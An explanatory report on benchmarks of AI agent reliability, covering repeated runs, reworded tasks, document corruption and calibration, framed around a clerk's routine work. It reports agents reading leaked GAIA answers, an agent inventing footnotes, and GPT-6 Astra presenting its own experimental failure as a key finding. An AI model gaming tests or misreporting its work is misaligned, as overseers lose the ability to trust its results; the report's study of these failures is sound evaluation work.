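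Some other tests come closer to the clerk's work. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave 23 models the small chores that economists use in experiments to make participants exert themselves. The models did well at addition, which economists have traditionally considered demanding. They did poorly at counting zeros. They also struggled to copy strings of characters exactly, as a clerk must with a customer reference or a bank account number, because they tended to alter special characters and spaces without flagging the change.

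Reading numbers from a picture is another weak point. In *PlotGround* (2026), models had to read values off charts from scientific papers. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, coming within 5 per cent of the true value on 87.5 per cent of the questions, but within 2 per cent on only 73.8 per cent. An error of up to 5 per cent may be acceptable for a quick impression of a trend, but not for a figure used in further calculations.

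Average scores can hide the point at which a model begins to fail, so *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tests every problem of a given kind, in order of size, until the model makes a mistake. The largest size the model handles without any error is its "zero-error horizon". GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of whole numbers up to 126, nearly 16,000 products, but gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. Its horizon was only four digits when it had to say whether a string of ones and zeros contained an even number of ones, because it failed on 11000.

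Sato made the model answer at once, without written reasoning or a calculator. An agent that runs a program to calculate would avoid the multiplication error, so the horizon of 126 applies to a restricted setup that few companies would choose for arithmetic. Sato replies that a model may not use the calculator when the numbers are small. Reasoning didn't always help either. In the ordinary web interface, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 often misjudged whether a short string of brackets was balanced.

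Errors are harder to study when they occur less than once in a thousand attempts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that measuring an error rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value would take about ten million ordinary trials. To reduce that number, they test random versions of a maths problem, note which ones the model fails, and then test more of that kind. They give each failure less weight in the final estimate to correct for having searched for failures. In the best case, this cut the number of trials needed by a factor of 156.

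The method works because the failures cluster. In one problem about coloured golf balls, 82 per cent of the failures by OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model involved the fraction 2/7. The model kept giving two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On another problem, the failure rates of two models with over 99.9 per cent accuracy differed 2.4-fold, at about one in 3,900 and one in 1,600. Kim and colleagues took the majority answer from 16 runs, so these errors persist even when the question is repeated. They tested small models, whose failure rates don't carry over to frontier models. But the clustering shows how a model could look flawless in a test of a few hundred questions and still fail regularly for a customer whose questions fall in one of the clusters.

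### Trick questions that spread online

In early 2026, a Mastodon user asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, many of them about whether models can infer conditions that people take for granted.

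For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model whether to walk or drive to a car wash and why, first once and then ten more times. He ran the test for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. Nearly every major model failed, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In Opper's *10x run results*, one model chose walking all ten times, with reasons such as saving fuel, so a second run would not have exposed its mistake. In Opper's later poll of 35 models, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving.

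The result also depends heavily on the instructions around the question. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly all 100 times when its only instructions were a short procedure for structured reasoning. The same procedure was then included in two longer sets of instructions, of the kind a company might use in a product. The model answered correctly in six of 20 trials with one set and in none of 20 with the other. A company that tests a model with a short prompt and then adds much longer instructions should therefore test it again.

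Scores on other unusual questions have changed quickly. SimpleBench has over 200 questions about everyday situations, some of them tricks. Its human baseline, from nine people, is 83.7 per cent, and the best model in late 2025 averaged 76.4 per cent over five runs. Since then, models have nearly solved the abstract puzzles of ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar problems. In November 2026 it listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5, 95.8 and 100 per cent on its three puzzle sets. Smaller models are far behind. Inkling 2 Small, listed the same month, scored 2.55 per cent on the newest set. One model's failure is therefore poor evidence that another will fail, even if both are new.

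People share trick questions because models fail them, so failure rates on these questions greatly overstate how often models fail in general. The reason models fail the car wash question may matter more to a company than the question itself. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the failure to salience bias, meaning that the model responds to the stated distance and neglects the unstated need to bring the car. An email sent in November about an office move in March has the same structure, because it displays the new address prominently but may not say that the old one should be kept until March. The car wash results give a company reason to test its agent on such emails, but it can't use them to predict how many the agent would get wrong.

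### Long series of easy steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can keep doing an easy task. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model was given one word, looked up the word's number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan or know any facts, so its mistakes could come only from carrying out the instructions.

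Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the 15th turn. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per step, that would have taken 69 turns.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model could see. Even with a record free of mistakes, the model was less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the record explained part of the decline. The more wrong totals they put into the record, the less accurate the model became, even though they counted only new mistakes and not the effects of old ones. They call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models showed it too. It may happen because models learn to continue a text in the way it has begun, so a record full of mistakes makes further mistakes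 more likely.

Models that reason before answering did not become more error-prone after earlier mistakes, and they could also complete far more steps in a single turn. The longest series a model could complete half the time was under four steps for DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning, over 100 for its reasoning counterpart R1, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and more than 2,100 for GPT-5. If the error rate per step is constant, the longest series GPT-5 could complete 99 per cent of the time would be about 30 steps.

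Unlike the running totals, customer emails don't depend on one another, but an agent that processes all 200 in one session still has its earlier work in context. If it is prone to self-conditioning, a few early mistakes could lead to more later. Starting a new session for each email would remove this risk with little downside. Current frontier models reason before they answer, so they are probably less prone to the effect, though the experiment didn't include office tasks.

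### Repeated edits to one document

New sessions don't help if the damage is in the file itself. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models edit the same documents many times, with a new session for each edit. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, music notation and programming. Each edit is paired with one that reverses it, so a perfect model would restore the original document. In one case, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into a file for each type of expense, then merges the files in date order. A program compares the result with the original, ignoring harmless differences such as 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g.

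After 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25 per cent of the content by this measure, and the average across all 19 models was about half. The table gives the similarity to the original, where 100 means no change, and the share of runs in which the score fell by at least ten points in a single round trip.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
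| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

Most of the damage came from a few large failures, although the averages suggest slow decay. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, these failures caused 86 per cent of the total loss, or more than 40 points per affected run, while the other runs ended with the document largely intact. A company could try to catch such failures automatically, for instance by counting the entries before and after each edit. This would work best with weaker models, which mainly delete content. The frontier models mostly altered content instead of deleting it, so the count would often still be right.

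Scores fell further with longer documents. GPT-5.4's score ended at 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 59.9 with documents of 10,000. Its usual score of 71.5 rose to 77.8 when irrelevant files were left out, and fell to 68.3 when it was given tools to search files and run code. Laban and colleagues had excluded tasks that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the tools had less chance to help than they would in many offices.

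The results also varied greatly with the kind of work. With Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved the document, but in most other fields few or none did. Splitting, merging and classifying caused more damage than local changes. Changing one phone number through a database form is a very local change, so a loss of 25 per cent is a poor guide to how well a model would handle the clerk's emails. It is more relevant to a price list or contract that an agent repeatedly rewrites in full.

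Microsoft, where Laban and colleagues work, later published a note on how to read the results. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a deliberate stress test with little human intervention between steps. It adds that the simple agent in the study doesn't represent commercial systems built for a particular workflow. The models are also several months behind the frontier, and progress has been fast, with scores rising from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4 in 16 months.

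Later studies suggest that better tools don't remove the problem. *DocOps* (2026) finds that agents often make an edit that looks right but breaks something less visible, such as a spreadsheet formula or a validation rule. It also finds that they lose track of the document's state over several edits. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on Microsoft Word documents. Many struggled even with single edits, and the strongest did worse when it had to combine several.

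Success rates in programming can also depend heavily on what the evaluator counts as success. The data company Snorkel AI hosts *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard that tests agents on extending software in stages. GPT-6 Astra solved 69 per cent of the stages under a lenient scoring rule and 16 per cent under the strictest. These are hard problems, so the scores aren't evidence about easy edits.

### From a test score to a company's error rate

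All these tests show that errors exist and what they look like. They can't show how often errors will occur in a particular job, because that depends on how often the job contains the difficult cases. *WordEval* warns that its scores represent "capability-space coverage rather than expected accuracy" on ordinary documents. Its edits are meant to cover Word's features, but an office may use a few of them every day and never use the rest.

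Suppose an agent makes errors on 5 per cent of invoices whose reference numbers contain unusual characters and on 0.1 per cent of other invoices. Its overall error rate is about 0.2 per cent at a firm where 2 per cent of invoices have such references, and about 2.1 per cent at a firm where 40 per cent do. If each firm loses $500 on an uncaught error and must check either all its invoices or none, the first should check none and the second should check all, because the break-even error rate is 0.25 per cent.

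As with the new suppliers, both firms could check only the risky invoices if they knew about the weakness, perhaps from a published test like the one on copying strings. They would have to look at their own invoices to find out how many they would need to check, and whether their own agent's error rates are anything like 5 and 0.1 per cent.

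## Tests that repeat and vary routine agent tasks

If a company tries an agent once on each of 50 typical requests and gets 45 good results, it can't tell whether the agent would fail on the same five every time or fail unpredictably. To find out, the company has to repeat the requests. It should also reword them, because customers phrase the same request differently. Researchers have run such tests mainly on simulated service desks, where an agent looks up a customer, applies the company's rules and changes a record.

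### A simulated shop and airline

Yao and colleagues devised pass^k for *τ-bench*, in which a language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline. The agent talks to this customer, reads and changes a database, and must follow a written policy. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money but wants to hear both amounts. The shop accepts only one return or exchange per order, so the agent should return the bottle for $54.04 and mention that the exchange would have saved $41.64.

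A program then compares the database with the one correct end state and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. An agent can still pass if it breaks the policy by processing a return without the customer's confirmation, because the database ends up the same either way.

The first results, from 2024, are now outdated. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, succeeded in 61 per cent of its attempts at the shop tasks and 35 per cent at the airline tasks. Its chance of completing a shop task eight times in a row was below 25 per cent. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every shop task, that figure would have been 2 per cent, so even then the failures clustered on particular tasks.

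The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One customer wanted a wrong address corrected in all orders, and the agent stopped after checking one. Another wanted to exchange two items, and the agent submitted the first separately, which used up the only exchange the shop allowed. When the researchers removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate in the shop fell by only 4.4 percentage points, which suggests that it had mostly relied on common sense. At the airline, where the rules on baggage and fares are less intuitive, the rate fell by 22.4 points.

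### How the Princeton study measures reliability

Rabanser and colleagues built on this work with a much broader test of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used two sets of tasks. The first was 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*, which remained after other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. The second was 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. People get over 90 per cent of GAIA questions right, but an agent may have to browse the web, open files and run code to reach the short answer.

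Each agent did each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then varied the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They made each of the agent's tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2. They also changed the format of the data, for instance by renaming fields or switching from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o searched the record of its actions for rule violations.

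From these runs the group calculates scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, each between 0 and 1. The most important part of consistency is outcome consistency. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share p̂ of its runs, it is

(2p̂ − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes out of five give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks, so an agent whose result on each task never varies scores 1. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task scores 0.64 in the long run. With only five runs per task it would average about 0.71, because it often gets five successes in a row by luck.

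The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources. The actions part compares which actions the agent took in its successful runs and in what order, and the resources part compares how long the runs took and how much they cost.

Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent that gets 80 per cent of tasks right in their original wording and 72 per cent right after rewording scores 0.9 for wording. The group averages this with the scores for tool failures and changed formats.

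For predictability the group uses the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts:

1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that states 90 per cent confidence and then fails the task scores 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because averaging would hide the great damage done by an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations.

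### What changed when the tasks were repeated or reworded

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website with the detailed results, gives outcome consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.87 for the 15 agents, averaged over both sets of tasks. Where the models allowed it, the researchers switched off the random choice of words that normally makes a model's answers vary. The remaining variation can come from rounding differences that depend on how busy the provider's computers are. A company can't remove that kind of variation by writing better instructions.

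Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The order matters to an auditor who has to follow the steps, but hardly matters to a customer whose phone number is correct either way.

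Rewording requests hurt the agents' performance more than tool failures did. The tracker's scores for wording range from 0.76 to 0.96, while ten of the 15 agents score at least 0.98 for tool failures. The group finds it counterintuitive that agents handle technical faults well but have trouble with rephrased requests. The paper's pseudocode suggests a simpler explanation for part of the difference. The software around the agent retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of recovery, before it passes an error to the agent. If the experiment ran that way, the agent saw an error on about 2 per cent of its calls instead of 20.

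Faulty rewordings may also explain some of the lost accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller's three checked bags become three bags the traveller will have "with me", which sounds like hand luggage. That example is in a different style from the rewordings behind the main results, but GPT-4o wrote both kinds. The only filter the researchers describe removes stray formatting and very short texts.

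Most of the strongest models lost little accuracy when the airline tasks were reworded, but several lost a lot on GAIA. In the airline simulation, an agent that reads a request slightly differently still has only a few actions to choose from, whereas on the open web it can end up on a different search altogether. This is mildly reassuring for the clerk's emails, since an agent that can only change a few database fields has fewer ways to go wrong.

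Newer models broke fewer rules. Across the tracker, the share of tasks without any violation ranges from 67 to 99 per cent. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on the airline tasks for all models. These errors are risky to leave unchecked because a refund of the wrong amount looks like any other refund in the accounts. The counts depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which the researchers list as a weakness. An outside reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, calls this a recursive problem because somebody would first have to establish how well one AI system judges the harm another has done.

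### Whether an agent knows which tasks it got wrong

An agent that could point to its own errors would need much less supervision. Two properties matter for this. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Discrimination is whether its confidence is higher on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong.

If an agent gets 180 of 200 customer records right and reports 90 per cent confidence in each, it is perfectly calibrated. The clerk knows to expect about 20 errors but still has to check all 200 records to find them. An agent that reported 60 per cent confidence in the right records and 50 per cent in the wrong ones would be badly calibrated but far more useful, because the clerk could find every error by checking the 20 records with lower confidence.

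Rabanser and colleagues score calibration by sorting the tasks into ten bands of stated confidence and comparing each band's average confidence with its success rate. They score discrimination by taking every pair of one success and one failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. An agent whose confidence is unrelated to whether it succeeds scores 0.5 on discrimination.

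Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The tracker's scores range from 0.54 to 0.75. The agent with the highest accuracy, 80 per cent, has the lowest discrimination. For most models on the airline tasks, setting aside the cases the model was least sure of would have worked no better than setting cases aside at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

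If the clerk checks the fifth of the records with the lowest confidence, a discrimination score of 0.75 means the clerk would see roughly just over half of the errors. With a score of 0.54, the clerk would see about a quarter, compared with 20 per cent in a random fifth. So even the best agent in the study would leave nearly half its errors unchecked. These estimates assume that errors are rare and that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong records.

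The PREreview reviewer objects that an agent's own statement of confidence is a poor measure because it depends on how one asks. Rabanser and colleagues reply that most companies have nothing better, because providers of frontier models don't give customers access to the models' internal workings and training a separate predictor takes many examples with known outcomes. The study therefore measures what a company could actually learn by asking the agent, which is the right measure here even if laboratories have better methods.

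In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of success before starting tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. All three were overconfident. The strongest, the openly available GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and by 15 on a harder one. On one task, GLM-5.2 and a much smaller model both predicted an 88 per cent chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and the smaller model in none.

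### Has reliability barely improved?

The study's main conclusion is that over 24 months, accuracy improved quickly but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. The latest version covers models up to May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It doesn't include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so it can't settle the question for current models. The overall score also may not accurately measure progress in the older ones.

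Agents that get most tasks wrong can still get high reliability scores. The weakest agent on the tracker gets 16.7 per cent of its tasks right and has a reliability score of 0.69, while the most reliable one gets 74.6 per cent right and scores 0.87. On Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* page, the top-ranked agent is 34.7 per cent accurate and places ahead of one that is 74.7 per cent accurate, because failing the same questions every time counts as consistency.

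Large improvements look small when scores are already near the top of the scale. The most reliable agent's error rate is 70 per cent lower than the weakest agent's, and its shortfall from a perfect reliability score is 58 per cent smaller. Measured this way, reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by much less than it appears to in the raw scores.

The averaging also gives little weight to outcome consistency, which matters most for supervision. It makes up one ninth of the overall score, the same as the stability of the agent's costs. The predictability score rises with accuracy even if the agent can't tell which tasks it got wrong. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model got 79.5 per cent of the tasks in one of the two sets right and scored 0.84 for predictability. It would have got the same score by claiming 79.5 per cent confidence on every task.

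The PREreview reviewer similarly argues that if consistent agents also tend to be well calibrated, the overall score counts the same quality twice, and that equal weights suit neither a bank nor a research assistant. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can choose their own weights or leave out dimensions they don't need, such as consistency for a brainstorming tool that should give different answers each time. They also settled on the list of measures before running the experiments, to avoid picking ones that supported their hypothesis. That answers the charge of bias, but an overall score with fixed weights is still a poor basis for a claim about progress, and the separate scores are more informative.

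One of those separate scores, outcome consistency, was wrong at first. Its original formula, still visible in a March 2026 copy of Princeton's *Methodology*, divided the variation between runs by the largest variation possible at that success rate. But it used an estimate of variation meant for small samples, which is always slightly too large here. Whenever the five runs disagreed, the score came out negative and the program set it to zero, so a task with four successes in five runs got the same score as one with three.

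Four outside readers spotted the mistake, and the group corrected it. The announcement of the first version had put outcome consistency at 30 to 75 per cent, which made the problem look worse than it does now. But the faulty score is still easy to interpret, as the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page, from before the correction, shows 0.538 for the airline tasks, or 14 out of 26. On the other 12 tasks, the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same request.

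The group also found that agents could access GAIA's answers. Each question was stored in a file with its correct answer, and although the agent was given only the question, it could open the folder containing that file. The names of other folders revealed that the task came from GAIA. In many cases the agent went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. Leaked answers raise accuracy without any gain in skill, so they could have exaggerated accuracy's lead over reliability. The group closed all three routes for the final version and says the general trend still holds.

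The same audit showed how much results depend on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A missing component made the agent fail every task that involved an Excel file, and another gap let it read certain files but not write any. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per set of tasks and acknowledge that others could give quite different results. The PREreview reviewer notes that companies mostly improve reliability through the scaffold, by adding retries, fallbacks and human approval steps. The study is therefore useful for comparing models in one plain setup, but it provides little evidence about how a product that a company has tuned for one job would behave.

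A more basic objection is that models will become reliable once they are capable enough, since an agent that is always right is also consistent and can safely claim to be certain. The group accepts this for perfect agents, but says current ones are far from perfect, so the pattern of their failures still matters. Agents can also be less accurate when customers phrase requests differently from the benchmark. The group expects models to remain imperfect for the foreseeable future because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

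The last part of the reply is weaker for simple tasks, because the clerk's emails don't get harder when models improve. The pattern of an agent's errors affects the decision to check only until the agent's error rate falls below the break-even point for every kind of email the company can tell apart.

### Newer models, twenty runs per task

Results for newer models come from a test much like *τ-bench*. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to a program. A run counts as a success only if the agent makes every required change to the database and no others. The table shows how often five of the models succeeded, and how many tasks each completed in all, some or none of its 20 runs.

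| Model | Average success | Always | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 gave mixed results on twice as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra is less accurate than GPT-5.4 but far more consistent. It has a 71 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 94 per cent for Kimi-K3, an open model from China. However, GPT-6 Astra completed more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3 without any failures.

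These results suggest that consistency is improving. The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in this test are much more consistent than the companies' earlier ones, although GPT-5.6 Sol was less consistent than GPT-5.4. A company that can recognise the tasks Astra never completes may find Astra more useful than GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 has a higher average. A model that succeeds twenty times in a row could still have a failure rate of up to 14 per cent on that task, so tasks marked "always" in the table may still need checking.

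Part of the difference between models may come from the simulated customers. Li and colleagues used two AI judges to find statements by these customers that had no basis in the task. The judges flagged 10.4 per cent of the customers' follow-up messages to GPT-5.4 and 1.7 per cent of those to Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers disagreed with many of the flags, so the true rates are uncertain. But a customer that invents a detail in one run and not in the next can make a consistent agent look inconsistent. Technical breakdowns in the test system also counted as failures.

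Most failures in this test looked like finished work. In 81 per cent of nearly 80,000 failed runs by 12 models, the agent changed something in the database and ended the conversation normally. In 67 per cent, the last reply from its tools also contained no error message, so a company relying on these signals to find failures would have missed about two-thirds of them. The most common fault was a wrong value in a field, and 43 per cent of the failed runs contained a change nobody had asked for.

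Other tests from 2026 also find large differences between one success and repeated success:

- On the hard programming tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on nine. Opus got full marks at least once on 47 tasks and Astra on 36. Opus therefore suits a company with a good automatic check, and Astra one that has to use the first result.
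- An agent that used GPT-5 to operate a computer through the screen, as many customer record systems require, completed about 78 per cent of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36 per cent every time, according to *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026).
- In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs and only 12 of them every time. A benchmark that ran each task once could have counted any of the 24 as a success.

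Repeating a task doesn't expose every kind of error. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests analysis in several stages and includes tasks where the right decision is to leave the planned route. Of the 13 agents that made three attempts, 11 never got any of these tasks right all three times. The same failures kept recurring, so comparing two runs would often have missed them.

### Why these tests can't measure rare errors

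Whether to stop checking simple tasks often depends on error rates well below 1 per cent, such as the $500 firm's break-even rate of 0.25 per cent. The Princeton study ran 26 airline tasks five times each under normal conditions, for a total of 130 runs per model. A model with an error rate of 0.25 per cent would complete all of them without a failure 72 per cent of the time, and a model with an error rate of 1 per cent would do so 27 per cent of the time. Even a perfect result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 2.3 per cent.

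That figure assumes 130 independent trials, but five runs of one task are a poor substitute for five different tasks. If failures depend mainly on the task, a perfect result on 26 tasks would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 11 per cent on similar requests. GAIA provides 825 runs per model. If none failed, the error rate could still be as high as 0.36 per cent, again on the generous assumption that the runs are independent. But the best models fail about a fifth of the tasks in the study, so it offers no direct evidence about tasks they almost never fail.

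More repetitions would help only up to a point. A thousand runs of each airline task would measure the failure rates on those 26 requests very precisely, but customers might make requests that the tasks don't cover.

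## Tests on real work and the claims drawn from benchmark scores

Before a company trusts an agent with its invoices, somebody usually looks up how well the model did on a test. Suppose the model got 96 per cent of a set of test invoices right, and the finance director decides that it can enter the company's own invoices without a check. The director has made four assumptions:

- The sample of tasks is right: the test invoices resemble the company's.
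- The scoring rule is right: it penalises the mistakes that would cost the company money.
- The conditions match: the agent had the same tools, instructions and computing time in the test as it will have at the company.
- The bar for success is high enough: a company can live with 96 per cent.

Any of these claims can be false even if the score is correct. The last is false for the firm that loses $500 on a wrong invoice, because it should keep checking until the error rate falls below 0.25 per cent.

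Psychologists ran into the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality. A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, argued in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) that people should ask whether each claim they base on a score is valid, not just whether the test is. The 96 per cent score may be good evidence that this year's model beats last year's without justifying a decision to stop checking its work.

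*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, and 27 per cent used tasks chosen for convenience. Questions taken from a no-calculator maths exam, for example, contain numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model can do well on them and still fail with larger numbers.

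### Where the inference can fail

Benchmarks of professional work contain few simple tasks, because tasks that every model passes can't be used to rank models. Benchmark builders disagree about which harder tasks to use instead. One approach is to choose tasks that reflect the labour market. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) uses O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, to map which kinds of work agent benchmarks cover. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call this approach a mistake, since much work isn't worth the price of the best models. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and law, and leaves out government and real estate. That selection makes sense for tracking where frontier models will matter most, but it moves the sample even further from a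 clerk's work.

The scoring rule can matter more than the choice of model. Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions as a safety measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the model's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, under two scoring rules. Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent and came second when the testers passed refused questions to another Claude model, but scored 55.56 per cent and came 94th when they counted refusals as failures. Over the testers' whole set of benchmarks, the same change lowered its score by only 0.22 points. The rule might therefore matter much more to a chemical company than to a company that processes invoices.

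The name of a score can also mislead. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51 per cent for Astra, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate is based only on questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to these instead of admitting that it didn't know. A rate of 51 per cent therefore doesn't mean that half of what Astra writes is false.

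Test conditions explain one of the largest gaps in the published figures for Astra. OpenAI reports 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, one of ARC Prize's puzzle sets. Fortune (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators also measured 99.9 per cent with a particularly powerful scaffold, but 63 per cent with the standard one. OpenAI says its own scaffold changes two settings and better matches real use. Even if it does, a company with a plainer setup should expect a score nearer the lower figure. OpenAI also reports the best score at any effort setting, and for one programming benchmark it gave Astra extra instructions, such as to avoid unrelated cleanup. A company that picks a cheaper setting or writes its own instructions is using a somewhat different system from the one tested.

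It is hardest to tell what standard a model's work meets when a score only compares models with each other, as Elo ratings do. Astra scored about 80 Elo points higher than Sol on AA-Briefcase, where models work through projects that would last several weeks, and about 80 lower on GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 80 points means winning about 61 per cent of direct comparisons, which doesn't show whether either model's work is usable. The opposite results also cast doubt on whether both benchmarks measure one general skill at office work. If they did, a new model should not get much better on one and much worse on the other.

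The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and has people compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. Import AI (2026) reports that the best rate rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026, when Fable 5 scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8. These rates are for whole projects, and the rate for a simple task such as changing phone numbers would be very different.

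### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

A company can avoid much of this guesswork by testing models on its own tasks. In February 2026, Anson Ho ran a test for Epoch AI with three tasks: rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, write an article from supplied data, and copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The copying is the closest of the three to the clerk's job, since Ho spends about two hours on it and calls it boring grunt work.

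The agents did badly at copying the article. Claude, working through a browser, couldn't select and copy the whole text, and after a restart it began reading the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but left out some of the footnotes and made up the ones it added. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho gave agents an even chance of managing this dull task by mid-2028, later than for the economic website, which would take a person several days of skilled programming.

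These agents are now several generations old, and three tasks chosen by one person are a small sample. In October, Epoch ran a larger test with six models and 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got a workspace and a Google account. Epoch scored the output against a rubric listing the requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet.

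Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65 per cent of the requirements. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. They also warn against treating 65 per cent as two-thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

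The missing 35 per cent can include errors like the one Astra made in one of those experiments. It had to run a pilot study of other AI models and set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up would have been misled about the models and might have planned the next study around the false finding.

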